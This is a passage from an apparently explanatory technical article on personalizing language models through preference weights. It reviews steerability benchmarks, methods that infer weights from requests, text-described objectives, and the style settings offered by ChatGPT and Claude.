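An order of priority, such as "be accurate, and be brief only if that doesn't reduce accuracy", is easier to imitate with weights. If accuracy scores are whole numbers and brevity varies by at most 10 points, the more accurate answer always scores higher when the weight on accuracy is above 10/11 (about 91 per cent). But reward models give continuous scores, so two answers may differ in accuracy by only 0.01. Ranking the more accurate one higher then requires a weight of more than 99.9 per cent, at which small errors in the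 accuracy score decide almost every choice. Training on more preferences with accuracy weights near 100 per cent would help a little, but a better solution is to treat nearly equal accuracy scores as ties.

A user may also want a quality to stay as it is. A weight of zero does not express this wish, because it means the user does not mind how the quality changes.

### Side effects when models rewrite text

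*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models follow wishes of this kind. A model rewrites a text to change some of its attributes and leave the rest alone. A program can calculate all four attributes used: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each attribute is scaled from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in four dimensions, and the user's goal is another point.

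Existing benchmarks mostly reflect common requests. Many people want a text to be longer and more formal, but few want it shorter and more formal, so a model could fail at the rarer request without losing many points. To avoid this, Chang and colleagues spread the starting texts evenly over the attribute space and drew goals at random around each one. The main test had 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and screen synopses, with 32 goals for each. Each goal changed three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7, and the prompt described these changes in words, such as "slightly more formal" or "much shorter".

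Call the starting text z₀, the goal z\* and the model's rewrite ẑ. The steering error is the distance between z\* and ẑ. It has two parts:

- miscalibration: the error along the line from z₀ to z\*, divided by the length of the requested change;
- side effects (which the paper calls orthogonality): the error at right angles to that line, divided by the length of the actual change.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7. The model returns a text with both at 0.6. The difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested change of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, and the whole move has a length of 0.42, so the side effects are 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

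The tested models behaved roughly this way, although all date from 2025 or earlier. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side effects, at 0.72. Its median steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing attribute levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were nearly as large as those of smaller models. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also tended to make it more formal. Its median error was 0.54 when asked to move the two attributes in opposite directions, compared with 0.40 when asked to move them together.

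Better prompts mainly improved calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific instructions and removing the request to change nothing else cut the median miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44, but the side effects remained severe.

Best-of-n selection helped more, with the best of four rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B having a median error of 0.40, lower than any larger model achieved with a single rewrite. However, each doubling of n reduced the error by at most 0.03, so even 128 attempts would leave it at about 0.25 or more. This was also an ideal case for selection, because the system could measure each candidate's distance from the goal exactly, without a reward model.

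Finally, Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, penalizing steering error and giving extra weight to under-represented goals. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table gives averages on new texts.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
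| Original model, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the total error by more than half and beat the best of 128 attempts, but side effects rose slightly. The original model's low figure for side effects is partly misleading. It copied the text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases, which avoids side effects by doing nothing, whereas the trained model never did this.

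Chang and colleagues also report that training narrowed the gap in side effects between requests to move the two attributes in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions. The gap fell from 0.114 to 0.005, which they take as a sign that the model learned to control the attributes independently. But it narrowed mainly because side effects on same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on opposite-direction requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

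### Changing requests and imprecise numbers

People may want different things from a model at different times. In PRISM, zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. The qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices in conversation. Kirk and colleagues caution that the task design or the particular models and conversations could explain this.

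Suppose a user wants the weights (0.7, 0.3) for work and (0.3, 0.7) for leisure, but can save only one setting and chooses equal weights. On the quarter-circle front from earlier, this user loses 7 per cent of the attainable score on every request, even if the model is optimal for every set of weights. Someone who wants equal weights but types (0.7, 0.3) loses the same amount. These losses are close to the 7.6 per cent that the worst-placed user lost with only three trained directions. With more than a handful of trained directions, errors of this size in the stated weights therefore matter more than the distance between trained preferences, and further training does not correct them.

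### Inferring the weights from the request

One response is to predict the weights, so that users don't have to supply them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network that reads a request and returns a preference vector. Its training data are answers that people preferred in existing comparisons. For each preferred answer, they score every objective with a reward model and convert the scores to weights:

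w_k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ).

With τ = 1, an answer scoring 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gives the weights (0.73, 0.27). This assumes that a preferred answer shows a good balance for its request. But a high score on an objective does not mean that the person gave that objective a high weight, and the zero of each reward scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes these weights to (0.5, 0.5) without changing anyone's choices.

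The predicted weights still improved training. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with weights tailored to each request won 47 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while one trained with equal weights won 41 per cent. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, the figures were 64 and 44 per cent. A single judge model rates general quality in both benchmarks, so the results show that answers were better on average, but not that people with different wishes got different answers.

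Liu and colleagues also present a theorem for the case where each request x has its own best weights w\*(x). It states that a policy trained with fixed weights loses at least a constant times the average of ‖w\*(x) − w_fixed‖². For predicted weights, they give a lower bound that approaches zero as the training data grow, and conclude that the loss also approaches zero. This does not follow, because only an upper bound could show that the loss is small. The theorem also assumes that the best weights depend only on the request, which excludes cases where two people want different answers to the same request.

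*Self-Guided Alignment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2026) addresses models that take target scores in the prompt, such as SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context. These models are trained on the real scores of existing answers, but in use they depend on scores that users make up. According to the paper, users lack the intuition to turn what they want into precise scores. Its model therefore has two outputs, one that predicts the scores from the request and one that writes the answer given those scores. Training minimises the usual text-prediction loss plus a multiple of the squared error in the predicted scores, and a variant replaces the text-prediction loss with DPO.

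Across six base models with one to eight billion parameters, the DPO variant won 58 per cent of comparisons with reference answers on HH-RLHF, 52 per cent on UltraFeedback and 56 per cent on HelpSteer2. The strongest earlier method, MODPO, won 56, 42 and 55 per cent.

Predicting the scores accounts for only part of this. Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran the version without DPO with every target score fixed at the maximum. For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, using predicted scores instead raised the win rate from 48.4 to 53.2 per cent on HelpSteer2, but only from 51.5 to 51.9 and from 42.1 to 42.4 per cent on the other two datasets.

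The averages also hide an imbalance. On HH-RLHF, the DPO variant of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 won 88 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness but only 36 per cent on harmlessness. Plain supervised fine-tuning won 60 per cent on harmlessness, so a user who cared mostly about harmlessness would have been better off with the simpler method.

### Back to the average user

Both methods predict weights from the request alone, so everyone who types the same words gets the same weights. A student with two minutes before class and a student planning an essay might both type "Summarize Romeo and Juliet", and a method that uses only those words cannot distinguish between them.

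The training losses determine which compromise the two students get. *Self-Guided Alignment* minimises squared error, so the best prediction is the average of the scores seen with that request. The loss in *Preference Orchestrator* gives the geometric mean of the weights, rescaled to sum to 1. If half the training examples for a request have weights (0.8, 0.2) and half have (0.2, 0.8), both averages are (0.5, 0.5). On the quarter circle, both groups then lose 14 per cent of the attainable score, however many preferences the model was trained on.

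Wang, Liu and colleagues observe that when a request contains little information, the model tends to predict high scores for everything. On HelpSteer2, most of the errors were below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a second cluster lay between 0.3 and 0.5, and a few exceeded 0.9. In one case, the model predicted a helpfulness of 0.91 for an answer that annotators had rated 0.

An average can also hide losses for some groups. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 randomly chosen people pick one model for the whole US sample. When all 100 were white, the average participant appeared to do better than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants did worse.

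Predicted weights are still useful as a default. Liu and colleagues suggest them for users who state no preference, and a request often contains clues, such as a mention of a class in two minutes. But when people type the same request and want different things, a system needs information about the person to serve each of them. *T-POP* (2025) gets it by having the user compare answers during use. It learns a reward function from these choices and uses it to steer a frozen language model. It selects comparisons that balance learning about the user against giving good answers immediately.

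### Stating qualities in words

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lets users name the qualities they want as well as set the weights. An objective can be any written description, such as "use concise language", so adding a quality requires no reward model or training. For each possible next token, the system compares the model's probability with and without the description in the prompt. The token's reward on that objective is the logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by a constant.

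The system adds up these rewards as the answer grows. If R_k is the total for objective k, the weights for the next token are proportional to

w_k · exp(−R_k/τ),

where w_k is the user's original weight. Objectives that lag behind therefore gain weight. The system multiplies together the token probabilities under the separate descriptions, each raised to the power of its current weight, and includes a prompt that states all the descriptions at once. It then exaggerates the difference from the model's ordinary behaviour in up to 80 small steps.

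This adjustment can override the weights a user asks for. At τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a user who asks for (0.8, 0.2) ends up with (0.60, 0.40) once the first objective leads by one point. At a lead of 1.4 points, the weights are equal. A larger τ would keep the weights closer to the user's request.

The main test used 945 requests, each with four randomly assigned preferences of equal weight. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. One measure was the share of answers that scored at least 3 on all four, which sets a minimum standard for each preference instead of adding up the scores.

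| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: all four met | Lowest score | Qwen3-8B: all four met | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences stated | 34% | 2.04 | 43% | 2.34 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 66% | 2.96 | 70% | 3.23 |
| MATO | 73% | 3.22 | 75% | 3.42 |

Most of the gain came from writing the preferences in the prompt. MATO added five to seven percentage points and took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as an ordinary model. In a smaller test, removing the weight adjustment lowered the share from 27 to 26 per cent and the average lowest score from 1.87 to 1.80, so the adjustment contributed little. All the methods generally did worse as the number of preferences rose from two to ten.

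### What assistants offer in late 2026

The style controls in ChatGPT and Claude use menus and written instructions, not numerical weights. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a default style or one of six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Since December 2025, as Engadget reported, users have also been able to adjust individual characteristics. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, these are warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each with the settings More, Default and Less. The menus allow 567 combinations. They have no setting for length, so the nearest menu choice for someone who wants short answers is the Efficient personality.

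OpenAI's descriptions of some settings specify both a change and the side effects to avoid, which is the kind of wish that Chang and colleagues tested. For example, choosing less warmth is supposed to make the tone more neutral while keeping answers as long and complete as before.

A user's chosen ChatGPT personality applies to all of their chats, though OpenAI notes that it does not control everything ChatGPT creates. When asked for code or an email draft, ChatGPT follows the instructions and context instead. This handles some of the variation between requests, but a TechRadar reviewer still wanted sliders rather than presets, and wanted different personalities for different chats.

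Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces the removal of the Concise, Explanatory and Formal style presets. Styles that users wrote themselves become skills, which they can switch on in a conversation with a typed command. Users can also describe the tone, format and approach they want in instructions that apply to every conversation or to a single project. Written instructions can state a word limit, an order of priority or an exception for certain tasks, none of which a preference vector can represent, but they work only if the model follows them.
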